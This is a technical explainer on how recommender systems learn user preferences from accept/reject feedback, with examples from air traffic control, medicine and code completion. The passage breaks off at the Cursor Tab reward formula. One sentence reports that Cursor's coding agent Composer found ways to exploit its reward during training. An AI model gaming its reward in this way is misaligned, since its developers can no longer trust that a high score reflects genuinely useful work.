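# Learning user preferences from accept and reject feedback on AI recommendations

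## What an accept or reject decision can tell a system

A recommender system is software that suggests things to people, such as a film to watch, a drug to prescribe or a heading to give an aircraft. Many of these systems also record how people respond and use this to choose later suggestions. The simplest record is accept/reject feedback, a person's yes or no to one recommendation. Online shops and streaming services rely heavily on feedback of this kind. It also arises in medicine, air traffic control and programming, where a trained person makes the decision and may like a suggestion that is wrong.

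Suppose an air traffic controller has two aircraft at the same altitude on crossing tracks. The software proposes turning aircraft A right so that it passes behind aircraft B. The controller clicks "reject" and does something else. The log now contains a description of the traffic, the proposal and the rejection.

This controller may dislike right turns, but may care more about whether one aircraft passes in front of the other or behind it. Some controllers do favor one direction. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) gave fourteen Swedish controllers the same conflict four times. Seven preferred to turn an aircraft right, and only one consistently turned one left. However, Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), examined controllers' solutions from three simulation studies and found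 that they were more consistent about which aircraft passed in front than about the direction of the turn.

An air traffic controller may also reject a proposed turn because they want a wider margin. Each turn implies a distance at which the two aircraft will pass, and controllers prefer different distances. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, split eighteen controllers by how close their usual margin was to the one the software aimed for. In one test condition, the median change to the proposed distance was 0 nautical miles for the half whose margins were closer to the software's and 2.57 for the other half.

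A controller may also reject a suggestion because they know something the software does not. In *Trustworthy AI*, a study of British controllers at work, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) describe how two controllers agree on the heading and level at which an aircraft will cross from one's airspace into the other's. Breaking such an agreement counts as bad controlling, and software with no record of it could easily propose a turn that breaks it. The study also suggests that controllers may reject suggestions because they distrust the software. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts a warning tool flagged were never conflicts, and that the skill lay in weeding those out. Sometimes the controller is busy and already has a workable solution in mind.

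All of these leave the same entry in the log.

### What the system records

A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose what to recommend, and is usually a trained model. The person's response is called feedback, which is conventionally divided into explicit and implicit. Explicit feedback is an opinion given on purpose, such as a star rating. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as an opinion, such as clicking, buying or viewing. *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (Liang, McInerney and colleagues, 2015) explains that implicit feedback is more common because ratings take effort, whereas clicks are produced in the course of using a service.

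Clicks are also easier to misread. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a recommender that shows people the interests it has inferred from their behaviour and lets them reject the wrong ones. In 41% of the rejections, people said they had viewed the material without personal interest in it. Another 29% concerned an interest that had passed.

Accept/reject feedback falls somewhere between explicit and implicit feedback. The person answers deliberately, but the question is "will you do this now?", which is narrower than "what do you prefer?".

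Some tools for experts also let the user modify the advice. In simulations that Westin and colleagues ran in Italy and Sweden, an air traffic controller could accept a proposed turn, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse its direction or change the aircraft's altitude instead. Only the Swedish version also had a reject button. A controller who keeps the proposed aircraft but turns it left instead of right suggests that the choice of aircraft was acceptable and the direction was not, which a rejection alone would not reveal. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how doctors and nurses respond to clinical software, identifies three pieces of information in a modification: the person prefers the new version, the original was roughly right, and the difference between the two shows which way to adjust.

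A person can accept or reject only the recommendations they are shown. This causes the most trouble with clicks, because an item without a click may be one the person disliked or one they never saw. Liang and colleagues give the example of a fan of alternative rock who has not played certain Radiohead tracks. Counting those tracks as dislikes would be a mistake, since they are probably good recommendations. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) models a click as occurring when the person has been exposed to an item and the item is relevant. The click log does not record either fact separately.

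A system that logs each recommendation with the user's answer avoids this confusion for the items it showed. It still has no evidence about the items it didn't show, and its own policy determines which those are. Singh and colleagues point out that once a system drops a recommendation because people kept rejecting it, it receives no further decisions that could reveal a mistake.

### A model of one decision

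The default option is what a person does after rejecting a recommendation, or would have done if the system had made none. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), which simulates people choosing where to spend their leisure time, an agent who declines a suggested place picks one unaided. The air traffic controller's default is to use their own solution, because if they did nothing the aircraft would come too close to each other.

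The standard model makes the probability of acceptance depend on how the advice compares with that default:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,u(s,r) - u(s,\text{default})\,]\big)$$

Here $s$ is the situation (the traffic, or the patient) and $r$ is the recommendation. The utility $u(s,r)$ measures how much the person values doing $r$ in that situation, and $u(s,\text{default})$ measures how much they value the default option. The bracket is the advantage of $r$ over the default, and it is negative when the default is better.

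The logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, turns a score into a probability. A score of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and −2 gives 12%.

The remaining parameter, $\beta$, represents how reliably the person follows their own preference. At $\beta = 0$, they are equally likely to accept or reject, whatever the advice. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, the person always takes the better option, however small the difference. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) calls it a "rationality" coefficient. Real people are somewhere in between. According to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page, controllers rejected 61 of 256 pieces of advice that were replays of their own earlier solutions. Some of those rejections may have had good reasons, but that many would be hard to explain with a model in which people always follow their preferences.

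The formula is a special case of a more general one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human feedback as a noisy choice from a set of options, in which the chance of picking an option is proportional to $e^{\beta u}$. With two options, the advice and the default, this becomes

$$\frac{e^{\beta u(s,r)}}{e^{\beta u(s,r)} + e^{\beta u(s,\text{default})}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta[u(s,r)-u(s,\text{default})]}}$$

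and the right-hand side is the acceptance model. Given enough decisions, a system can work backwards from the answers to an estimate of $u$.

### What follows from the model

Whether a person accepts advice depends on how much better or worse it is than their default, so the decision doesn't measure the advice's value on its own. If $\beta = 1$ and the advice is worth 2 to the person, they accept it 88% of the time when the default is worth 0, but only 12% of the time when the default is worth 4. Adding 10 to the utilities of both the advice and the default leaves these rates unchanged. An expert will therefore usually reject good advice if they already have a better idea, and may well accept poor advice if they have no idea of their own.

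Jeon and colleagues apply the same logic to a person who rewards or punishes a robot. They treat punishment as a sign that the robot did worse than the person expected, so one person may reward a performance that another, who expected more, would punish. They also warn that when the system has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, it may guess wrong and learn the wrong thing. Recording what the expert did after rejecting the advice, instead of only a yes or no, removes much of this guesswork.

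A second limit is that decisions alone cannot separate $\beta$ from the scale of $u$, and more data of the same kind will not help, because the two appear in the formula only as a product. An advantage of 2 with $\beta = 1$ gives an acceptance probability of 88%, and so does an advantage of 0.5 with $\beta = 4$. The first person has a stronger preference but acts on it less reliably, so the two people's logs look alike. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* makes this point for choice models in general (the one here is a logit model). *Nested logit* (2026) shows that it also holds in more elaborate versions, where multiplying every scale by a constant and dividing every coefficient by the same constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

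The usual remedy is to fix one of the two by convention, commonly by setting $\beta$ to 1 and letting $u$ absorb its effect. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) instead holds the utilities fixed, in which case choices reveal the sensitivity parameter (its counterpart of $\beta$) as long as the options are not all worth the same.

The ambiguity between a weak preference and noisy choices matters little for one person giving one kind of feedback, because a system can still estimate the ratios between that person's preference weights. If $u$ is a weighted sum of separation distance and delay, the log can still show how much delay a controller will trade for an extra mile of separation. The ambiguity matters more when a system compares people or combines kinds of feedback that differ in reliability. A controller who accepts 73% of right turns may have a weaker preference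 for them than a colleague who accepts 88%, or may have the same preference but act on it less consistently.

The model also does not account for a habit of accepting. In the model, someone who accepts everything looks like someone for whom the advice is always far better than the default, not someone choosing at random, who would accept 50% of the time. Near-total acceptance does occur in practice. In one of the experiments that Westin and colleagues reported in 2015, five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, and two people agreed in the questionnaire that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. An extra constant in the formula could represent the habit, but accept and reject decisions alone cannot distinguish that constant from a default option that is always poor.

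Then there is the question of how much a single answer can carry. Information theory measures this in bits, one bit being what it takes to settle a fair coin toss. If the system expects acceptance with probability $p$, the average information in the answer is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average information from a decision peaks at 1 bit when $p$, the probability of acceptance, is 50%, and falls to 0.47 bits when $p$ is 90%. When users accept nearly all of a system's recommendations, each acceptance provides little information. At 90%, an acceptance provides only 0.15 bits and a rejection 3.3, so the rare rejections supply about 70% of the information.

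Even these figures are upper limits, because part of each answer is noise. Suppose the system assigns equal probability to two descriptions of the controller: one who likes right turns and accepts 88% of them, and one who dislikes them and accepts 12%. The answer to one proposed right turn carries a full bit, but just under half of that bit helps identify which description is true. Even that estimate is generous, because it allows only two explanations for a rejection. Richer responses have a higher limit. Westin and colleagues sorted controllers' own turns into sixteen classes, and a choice among sixteen equally likely classes carries four bits.

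### Expert settings

For a film, the viewer's own satisfaction is a reasonable standard. Jameson, Willemsen and colleagues (2015), in *Human Decision Making and Recommender Systems*, assume that a recommender's main goal is to help people make choices they will ultimately be satisfied with. On that assumption a rejected recommendation is no problem, so long as the chooser ends up content. (Accepting is still not the same as being satisfied: a film that looked good at eight may be dull by nine.)

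In an expert setting, a trained person makes decisions whose quality depends partly on things other than that person's tastes, and someone else often bears the consequences. Procter and Rouncefield give an air traffic controller's primary objective as safety, which means keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. Whether the controller likes a solution has no effect on that distance, and the people on board are the ones at risk. Similarly, patients bear the risk of a doctor's decisions, and a program's users bear the risk when a programmer accepts faulty code.

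Personal preference still matters in air traffic control. Many conflicts have several safe solutions, and Westin and colleagues argue that the human can be the best judge when there is no agreed standard for which is best. A controller who rejects a recommended turn may prefer another safe option, or may judge that the turn is not safe enough. The model combines both reasons in a single $u$.

The definition of $u$ therefore matters. Jeon and colleagues define it as what the person wants. Singh and colleagues use almost the same equation for clinicians, with $\beta$ rising with the clinician's skill, but they define $u$ as the true value of the treatment in its clinical and financial context. That is a much stronger assumption. Decisions can show what experts act on, but it takes separate evidence to show whether that is what is best for the patient, so Singh and colleagues propose checking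 the learned values against patients' later outcomes.

There are three main views of how a system should use these decisions. The first is that it should aim for acceptance, because experts know their work and advice they will not take helps nobody. The second, which Singh and colleagues defend, is that the system should interpret each decision before learning from it, since rejections for lack of time and rejections on medical grounds call for different changes. The third is that the system should aim for good outcomes; *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) measures an adviser by how much it improves the decisions that expert and adviser reach together, minus the burden of advising. The views differ on whether an expert's rejection counts against the advice and whether a rising acceptance rate is good news. They differ most on what the system should learn when an expert rejects a recommendation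 and the later result suggests it was right.

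## How a system estimates one person's preferences

Under all three views, a system must first use a log of yes and no answers to predict what one person will accept. The oldest method, relevance feedback, comes from document search. Users mark results as relevant or irrelevant, and Rocchio's algorithm adjusts the weights of the words in the query accordingly.

### A model of one person

A personal model can be very small. Suppose the software describes each turn it proposes to an air traffic controller with two numbers, called features. The first is 1 for a right turn and 0 for a left turn. The second is 1 if the turned aircraft would pass in front of the other one and 0 if it would pass behind. A right turn that passes behind is then $x=(1,0)$, and a right turn that passes in front is $x=(1,1)$. The model has one weight per feature, and it predicts

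$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma(w\cdot x)$$

where $w\cdot x$ means each feature times its weight, added up. This is logistic regression. It is also the acceptance model from the previous section, with $w\cdot x$ in place of $\beta$ times the advantage over the default. (Neither feature describes the default option, so this toy version assumes the default is always equally good. A real system would add features of the traffic.)

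After each answer the system adjusts the weights:

$$w \leftarrow w+\eta\,\big(y-\sigma(w\cdot x)\big)\,x$$

Here $y$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, so the term in brackets is the difference between the answer and the prediction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the weights move. When the prediction is close to the answer, the weights change very little. The weight of any feature that is 0 stays the same.

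With $\eta=1$ and both weights starting at 0, three answers give the following.

| Proposed turn | Predicted acceptance | Answer | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, passing behind (1,0) | 50% | Accept | (0.5, 0) |
| Right, passing in front (1,1) | 62% | Reject | (−0.12, −0.62) |
| Right, passing behind (1,0) | 47% | Accept | (0.41, −0.62) |

The model now predicts that the controller will accept 60% of right turns that pass behind and 45% of those that pass in front. It also predicts 35% for a left turn that passes in front, although the controller has never seen a left turn.

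The middle row shows a weakness of the update, which cannot isolate the feature that caused a rejection. Both features were present when the controller rejected the turn, so the update lowered both weights by the same amount. For one step, the model predicted that the controller would probably reject the kind of turn they had just accepted. The third answer corrected most of this error, but only contrasting examples like it can separate the features. If the real cause, such as an agreement with a neighbouring controller, is not among the features, the update will still lower the weights of whichever features are present.

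The system can also become overconfident. If it trained on these three answers repeatedly, the weights would grow without limit, because a model with enormous weights fits the answers perfectly. Such a model predicts certain acceptance for passing behind and certain rejection for passing in front, but three answers are too few to justify that certainty.

The usual cure is a prior, which is a starting guess about the weights together with a statement of how firmly to hold it. Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, choose the weights that minimise

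$$\tfrac12\sum_i q_i\,(w_i-m_i)^2\;-\;\sum_j \ln P(y_j\mid x_j,w)$$

The first sum penalises weights for moving away from the starting guess $m_i$, and $q_i$ sets the size of the penalty. The second sum rewards weights that make the observed answers likely. With starting guesses of 0 and $q_i=1$, the controller's three answers give weights of (0.35, −0.47), and the predictions for the two kinds of right turn are 59% and 47%. With a firmer prior of $q_i=4$, the same answers move the weights only to (0.11, −0.12), and the predictions are 53% and 50%.

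The method also tracks how uncertain each weight is. With $q_i=1$, each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1, and the three answers reduce these to about 0.76 and 0.89. The standard deviation for passing in front is still nearly twice the size of the estimated weight. Chapelle and Li process answers in batches and use the result of each batch as the prior for the next. In their test on simulated advertising clicks, the model's 95% intervals contained the true click rate 95.1% of the time, so the uncertainty estimates can be reliable even with this fairly crude method. A later section covers how many decisions it takes to reduce the uncertainty to a useful level.

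### Borrowing from other people

A system with many users can take its starting guess for a new controller from a group model instead of starting at 0. The estimate then begins at the average controller's weights and changes as the new controller's answers come in. This helps during the cold start, when the system has too few decisions from a new user to tell that user from others.

Matrix factorisation goes further and learns the features as well as the weights. Imagine a grid with a row for each person and a column for each item, mostly empty. The method gives each person $u$ a short list of numbers $a_u$ and each item $i$ a list $b_i$ of the same length, and predicts the cell as $a_u\cdot b_i$. Nobody decides what the numbers stand for. For star ratings, the system picks them to minimise

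$$\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}}(r_{ui}-a_u\cdot b_i)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\|a_u\|^2+\sum_i\|b_i\|^2\Big)$$

where $r_{ui}$ is the rating and the $\lambda$ term acts like a prior centred on 0. Since many people's ratings shaped each $b_i$, one rating from a new person carries information about every item with a similar list.

This objective skips the empty cells, which works for ratings because people give low ones too, but fails for viewing records. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a television recommender whose only data was what people had watched. Ignoring the empty cells would have left it with only positive examples. Treating every empty cell as a dislike is no better, because the viewer may never have heard of the programme.

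Their solution splits each cell into a preference and a confidence. The preference $p_{ui}$ is 1 if the person watched any of the programme and 0 otherwise. The confidence is $c_{ui}=1+\alpha r_{ui}$, where $r_{ui}$ is now the number of times the person watched it through, and $\alpha=40$ worked well in their experiments. The system then minimises, over every cell in the grid,

$$\sum_{u,i}c_{ui}\,(p_{ui}-a_u\cdot b_i)^2+\lambda\Big(\sum_u\|a_u\|^2+\sum_i\|b_i\|^2\Big)$$

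A programme watched once gets a weight of 41, and an unwatched one gets 1. Hu and colleagues treat a higher viewing count as stronger evidence that the viewer likes the programme, but not as a measure of how much, since people may watch a favourite film once and a tolerable series every week.

A one-number version shows what the weights do. Say a crime drama has $b=1$, a second crime drama 0.8 and a cookery show −1, and that $\lambda=1$. A new viewer watches the first drama once and neither of the others. With the item numbers fixed, the best value for the viewer is

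$$a_u=\frac{\sum_i c_{ui}\,b_i\,p_{ui}}{\sum_i c_{ui}\,b_i^2+\lambda}=\frac{41}{41+0.64+1+1}\approx0.94$$

so the second drama scores 0.75. If all three cells had a weight of 1, $a_u$ would be 0.27 and the second drama would score only 0.22. The unwatched programmes would have drowned out the one viewing.

Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, object to putting zeros in the empty cells at all. Those are the cells the system will later have to rank, and a model flexible enough to fit its training data exactly would predict 0 for every one of them. Only the penalty on large numbers prevents this. Their alternative is to learn from pairs, on the assumption that a person prefers an item they chose to one they did not. If $s_{ui}$ is the predicted score, the system maximises

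$$\sum_{(u,i,j)}\ln\sigma(s_{ui}-s_{uj})-\lambda\|\Theta\|^2$$

where $i$ is an item that person $u$ chose, $j$ is one they did not, and $\Theta$ collects all the numbers in the model. This has the same form as the acceptance model, with item $j$ playing the part of the default option. Training draws a pair at random and adjusts the person's list:

$$a_u\leftarrow a_u+\eta\big[(1-\sigma(s_{ui}-s_{uj}))(b_i-b_j)-\lambda a_u\big]$$

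Apart from the penalty, this is the single-person update again, with $y=1$ and the difference between the two items as the features.

Rendle and colleagues tested the method by hiding one choice per person and checking how often the model ranked it above items that person had never chosen. On a sample of Netflix data, pairwise training with 8 numbers per person did about as well as Hu and colleagues' objective with 128. They also calculated the best score that any single ranking for everybody could achieve, and even simple personalised methods clearly beat it. This suggests that personalisation helps, at least for predicting which films people will rate.

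### "Not accepted" and "rejected"

Pairwise training makes a milder assumption about empty cells, but it still treats not being chosen as evidence against an item. Accept/reject logs provide better evidence because they separate the items a person rejected from those they never saw.

Suppose the viewer in the television example presses "thumbs down" on the second crime drama instead of just not watching it. The preference is 0 either way, but a deliberate answer deserves a high confidence, say 41 instead of 1. The viewer's number then drops from 0.94 to 0.59, and the drama's score from 0.75 to 0.47. The score stays above 0 because the model has only one number per person. Representing somebody who likes one crime drama and dislikes another takes a longer list of numbers.

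In pairwise training, a system can use only pairs in which the person accepted one item and rejected the other, leaving out unseen items. This gives far fewer pairs but more reliable ones. Some current recommenders also use a rejection immediately. They remove the item from the candidates and tell a language model about the rejection, as text, when it makes its next proposal. Others let people reject what the system has concluded about them. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes recommenders in which a user can correct a stored preference in ordinary language before the next recommendation.

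### Correcting for what the system chose to show

Even a log with clear rejections covers only the proposals the system showed. Suppose the software proposes passing in front on 90% of occasions in light traffic but only 10% in heavy traffic, because it predicts that busy controllers will refuse. Over 100 occasions of each kind, one controller accepts 72 of 90 such proposals (80%) in light traffic and 2 of 10 (20%) in heavy traffic. The acceptance rate in the log is 74%. If the software had made the proposal every time, the rate would have been about 50%, the average of the rates in light and heavy traffic.

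Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this with a technique from medical statistics. They compare showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug: in both cases, the records cover only the people who received it, and somebody chose who they were. The correction divides each observation by the probability of observing it, called the propensity:

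$$\hat R=\frac{1}{U\,I}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}}\frac{\delta_{ui}}{P_{ui}}$$

Here $U$ and $I$ are the numbers of users and items, $\delta_{ui}$ is the quantity to average, such as the system's prediction error, and $P_{ui}$ is the propensity. For the controller, the 72 acceptances in light traffic count as 72/0.9 = 80, and the 2 in heavy traffic count as 2/0.1 = 20. The total is 100 acceptances in 200 occasions, or 50%. The same weights can be used in the matrix factorisation objective, so that rarely seen cells count for more in training.

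The uncorrected average can be badly wrong. Schnabel and colleagues built a test in which they knew every rating but revealed only 5% of them, mostly high ones. Two sets of predictions had true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The uncorrected estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which ranked the two sets in the wrong order, while the corrected estimates matched the true errors. The correction also helped on real data. When trained on Yahoo users' ratings of songs they had chosen to rate, the corrected model had a mean squared error of 0.989 on randomly chosen songs, against 1.891 for ordinary matrix factorisation. On a smaller set of coat ratings, the gain was modest (1.093 against 1.202).

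The drawback is a noisier estimate. In the controller example, the estimate depends heavily on just ten heavy-traffic cases. One more acceptance in heavy traffic would raise it from 50% to 55%, while one more in light traffic would raise it by about half a percentage point.

The method also needs every propensity to be above zero, which is the more serious limit for a system that always shows its top choice. Such a system shows that choice with probability 1 and everything else with probability 0, so its log contains no feedback on the other items to reweight. Even for the Yahoo songs, Schnabel and colleagues estimated the propensities using a small sample of ratings on random songs. If a log is to be corrected later, the system has to add some randomness to what it shows and record the probabilities it used.

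### Exploring on purpose

Choosing between the option that looks best and one that might be better is called a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A greedy system, which always picks the current favourite, can get stuck on a worse option. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The system starts with an estimate of 50% for each. If it tries the worst option first and succeeds twice, it will probably keep choosing it, because that option's estimate settles near 70% while the untried options stay at 50%.

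Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933 work on clinical trials, avoids this by letting uncertainty influence the choice. For each option, the system counts acceptances $S$ and rejections $F$, and represents its uncertainty about the true acceptance rate with a Beta$(S+1,F+1)$ distribution. The distribution is wide when there are few answers and narrow when there are many. The system then draws one random rate from each option's distribution and recommends the option with the highest draw.

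In another example from Russo and colleagues, two options have had 1,000 tries each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third has had five tries with two successes. A greedy system would always show the first option. Thompson sampling shows the first with probability 82%, the second almost never, and the third with probability 18%, which is also the probability that the third is the best. If the draws are 0.59, 0.41 and 0.66, the system shows the third option. If the person accepts it, the option's curve changes from Beta(3,4) to Beta(4,4), and its chance of being shown next time rises from 18% to about 29%. If the person rejects it, the chance falls to about 10%.

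LinUCB replaces the random draw with a fixed bonus for uncertainty. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, designed it for the front page of Yahoo, where both the articles and the readers keep changing. For each article $k$ it calculates

$$\hat\theta_k\cdot x+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_k^{-1}x}$$

and shows the article with the highest total. The first term is the predicted chance of a click for a reader with features $x$. The second is large when the system has seldom shown that article to similar readers, because the matrix $A_k$ summarises the readers who have already seen it. On more than 33 million recorded events, LinUCB earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit method that ignored readers' features, and its advantage was larger when data were scarcer.

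Chapelle and Li apply the same idea to logistic regression, so it can be used in the controller example from the start of this section (with the $q_i=1$ prior). If $\alpha=1$, a right turn passing behind scores 1.11 and one passing in front scores 1.06, so the system proposes passing behind. If $\alpha=2$, the scores are 1.87 and 2.23, and the system proposes passing in front, the kind of turn the controller has just refused, because a single rejection is weak evidence. The controller may well think the software is ignoring the rejection.

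In Chapelle and Li's advertising simulation, most of the improvement over random choice came from learning, and exploration added a little more. The shortfall from the best possible choices was 31.95% when advertisements were shown at random and 5.00% for a greedy system, which learned but never explored. It was 4.14% for the best version of LinUCB and 3.72% for the best version of Thompson sampling. Chapelle and Li suggest that the greedy system did well because the stream of different users and pages made it try different advertisements anyway. A system that advises one expert on similar cases gets less of this variety.

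### Why exploration costs more with a clinician

When a news site explores, usually the worst that happens is that a reader ignores a headline. In the three-option example, showing the third option instead of the favourite reduces the expected number of clicks by about 0.17, the difference between their expected click rates. The reader loses almost nothing, and another reader soon arrives.

A clinician who gets an exploratory recommendation must spend time judging it. If they reject it, they may trust the next one less. If they accept it and it is wrong, the patient is harmed, and a bandit that counts acceptances will record a success. The calculation that justifies exploration on a news site does not include these effects.

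A system that learns from one person also has far fewer recommendations in which to make up for the acceptances it loses while learning. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a bound for Thompson sampling. With $K$ options and $T$ recommendations, the expected total loss grows no faster than $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, the bound for ten options is about 0.01 lost acceptances per recommendation over a million recommendations, but about 0.44 over 300. The guarantee is therefore reassuring for a website but too weak to be much use for one doctor's decisions.

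In other simulations, Chapelle and Li found that exploring less often lowered the average loss, but the loss became very large in some runs. If every clinician has a personal model, each clinician's experience corresponds to one run, so a few clinicians would be stuck with a poor model.

A better approach is to limit what the system may explore. The leisure-travel simulation in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* addresses a similar problem, since someone who drives across town for a disappointing meal cannot get the time back. The paper proposes two tests that a system could apply before recommending anything. The first requires a high enough probability that the person will end up better off than if they had stayed at home. The second requires that the recommendation is not expected to be much worse than the person's best alternative. If no option passes,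 the system recommends nothing. A medical version would test for benefit to the patient and explore only among treatments that pass. This is easier when several options are known to be safe, as in many air traffic conflicts, than when safety is in doubt.

### Recommenders that keep a memory in words

Many recent recommenders use a language model and store information about a person as text. *KVUse* (2026) contrasts these with earlier language-model recommenders, which put the person's raw history into the prompt for every request and ask for a ranking. The newer ones keep a profile between requests and revise it when new feedback arrives. The language model then scores the candidates using the profile and the most recent events. A controller's profile might include that they usually pass behind, and that they rejected one right turn because of an agreement with the next sector.

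The main advantage of a written profile is that it can record the reason for a rejection, provided somebody gave one. Logistic regression would have attributed the rejection to the right turn. Without a stated reason, a system that keeps a written profile still has to infer which attribute mattered. *Seeing and Reflecting* (2026) finds that existing systems often update their profiles coarsely, with no rule for which attribute of an item to reinforce or correct. It proposes first comparing items to identify the attributes that matter to the person, then updating only those.

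A text profile has drawbacks that a list of weights does not. According to *When Memory Takes Gradients* (2026), the language model rewrites the profile one step at a time, and ranking errors cannot adjust the stored text directly, so the paper stores learned vectors instead. A text profile also has no learning rate or prior, so nothing fixes how far one rejection should change it. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, describes a related fault in which a few accidental clicks override a stable preference when a system cuts a long history short. Old preferences can also linger, and *CORAL* (2026) notes that most such memories lack a full process for extracting, merging, updating and forgetting preferences.

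Several 2026 systems do in text what matrix factorisation does with numbers. Most memories cover one user in isolation, so *MemRec* (2026) links users and items in a graph and passes new findings along the links. *AMEM4Rec* (2026) also pools patterns across users, and aims to do so without a separately trained matrix model. In *Personalized Communication Skills for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026), a program acting for one user makes a first choice, consults evidence from other users and may then revise that choice. *CRAFTS* (2026) argues that a recommender must know how to use remembered preferences to compare candidates, so it builds a bank of reusable comparison methods.

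*Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent design for learning from accept and reject answers. It uses two small language models, one to recommend items and one to simulate the user. The recommender receives a person's history and twenty candidate items, and proposes one with a short reason. The simulated user answers "like" or "dislike", rates the strength of that answer from 0 to 1, and gives a reason in under twenty words. The system stores the whole exchange in memory. After a "dislike", it removes the item from the list and the recommender proposes another. The session ends at the first "like" or after five proposals.

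So far the system has learned only within one session. To make the learning last, the recommender writes a lesson of under 35 words that names no particular item. The system replays the session with the lesson in the prompt, and keeps the lesson only if the right item (the one the real person chose next) now comes up earlier. It then trains the remaining lessons into the model. A "teacher" copy of the model is given a lesson and the right item, a "student" copy gets neither, and training moves the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. The training uses different sessions from the ones that produced the lessons, matched by the kind of mistake. The simulated user learns in the same way. The lessons are therefore shared between everyone, as in a group model, while personal information stays in the history and the session's memory.

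After six rounds, the system ended on the right item in 19.0% of sessions with music data, 15.8% with films and 27.1% with musical instruments. RecoWorld, which learns from a numerical reward, reached 12.5%, 10.8% and 18.5%. The candidates were hard to tell apart because the nineteen wrong ones were the top predictions of a conventional recommender. Xia and colleagues attribute the lead to the written reasons, which a single reward number leaves out. The comparison alone cannot establish this, because the systems differ in other ways, but a second test supports it. A teacher given only the right item produced a worse recommender than one also given a lesson.

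These results are hard to apply to experts because the training relies on knowing the right item, which a real rejection does not reveal. Recording what the expert did instead would provide a candidate, though the expert may have been wrong.

The other problem is that a simulated user, not a real person, accepted and rejected the recommendations. Xia and colleagues tested the simulated user on an item a person had chosen and three likely alternatives. It scored between 0.18 and 0.29 on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed likes and false ones. If each of the four items counts once, a simulated user that liked everything would score 0.40. *Code as Agent Harness* warns that simulated feedback may not match real behaviour, especially when recommendations change what people later prefer.

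## The view that acceptance is the right target

Learning from real users is one way to avoid the errors of a simulated user. Code-completion tools are well suited to this. They suggest what a programmer might write next, often as grey text at the cursor in the editor. The programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. A popular tool can collect millions of these responses a day.

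The case for training on accept and reject decisions starts with the fact that programmers know what they are trying to build, whereas the tool has to infer it from the code so far. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, accordingly treat developers as expert judges of their own productivity. They matched 2,047 survey responses from users of GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, with their usage records. The share of suggestions a person accepted predicted how productive they felt better than any other single measure, including how much of the accepted code remained unchanged up to ten minutes later. But the correlation was weak, at 0.24, so acceptance rates explained about 6% of the variation in the survey scores.

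Learning from real users also avoids the error that comes from simulating them. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. They also say that real users are "less forgiving" than a benchmark when a model cheats, although Composer, the coding agent they were training, did find ways to exploit its reward. A company also doesn't need a separate model of what people like. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method, in which pressing Tab counts as an acceptance and ten seconds without a press counts as a rejection.

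Acceptance is also more informative than a survey answer because users have more to lose by being wrong. Someone who accepts bad code has to find the fault and delete it, on top of the time they spent reading it, while someone who wrongly ticks "useful" in a survey loses nothing. Pressing the key takes almost no effort, so this argument depends on people thinking about the later work before they press it.

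### The reward for Tab

Cursor's completion model, Tab, is the fullest example. It runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. At each request it can suggest an edit or show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trained a new version on users' decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Cursor released it in September 2025 (C# Corner, *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

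The obvious reward would be 1 for each acceptance and 0 for anything else. A model trained on that would interrupt constantly, because even a suggestion with a 1% chance of acceptance would beat silence. Rewarding the acceptance rate would cause the opposite problem, since a model could score 100% by making one safe suggestion a day. Jackson and colleagues' illustration avoids both problems by giving 0.75 for an acceptance, −0.25 for a rejection and 0 for silence. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

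$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

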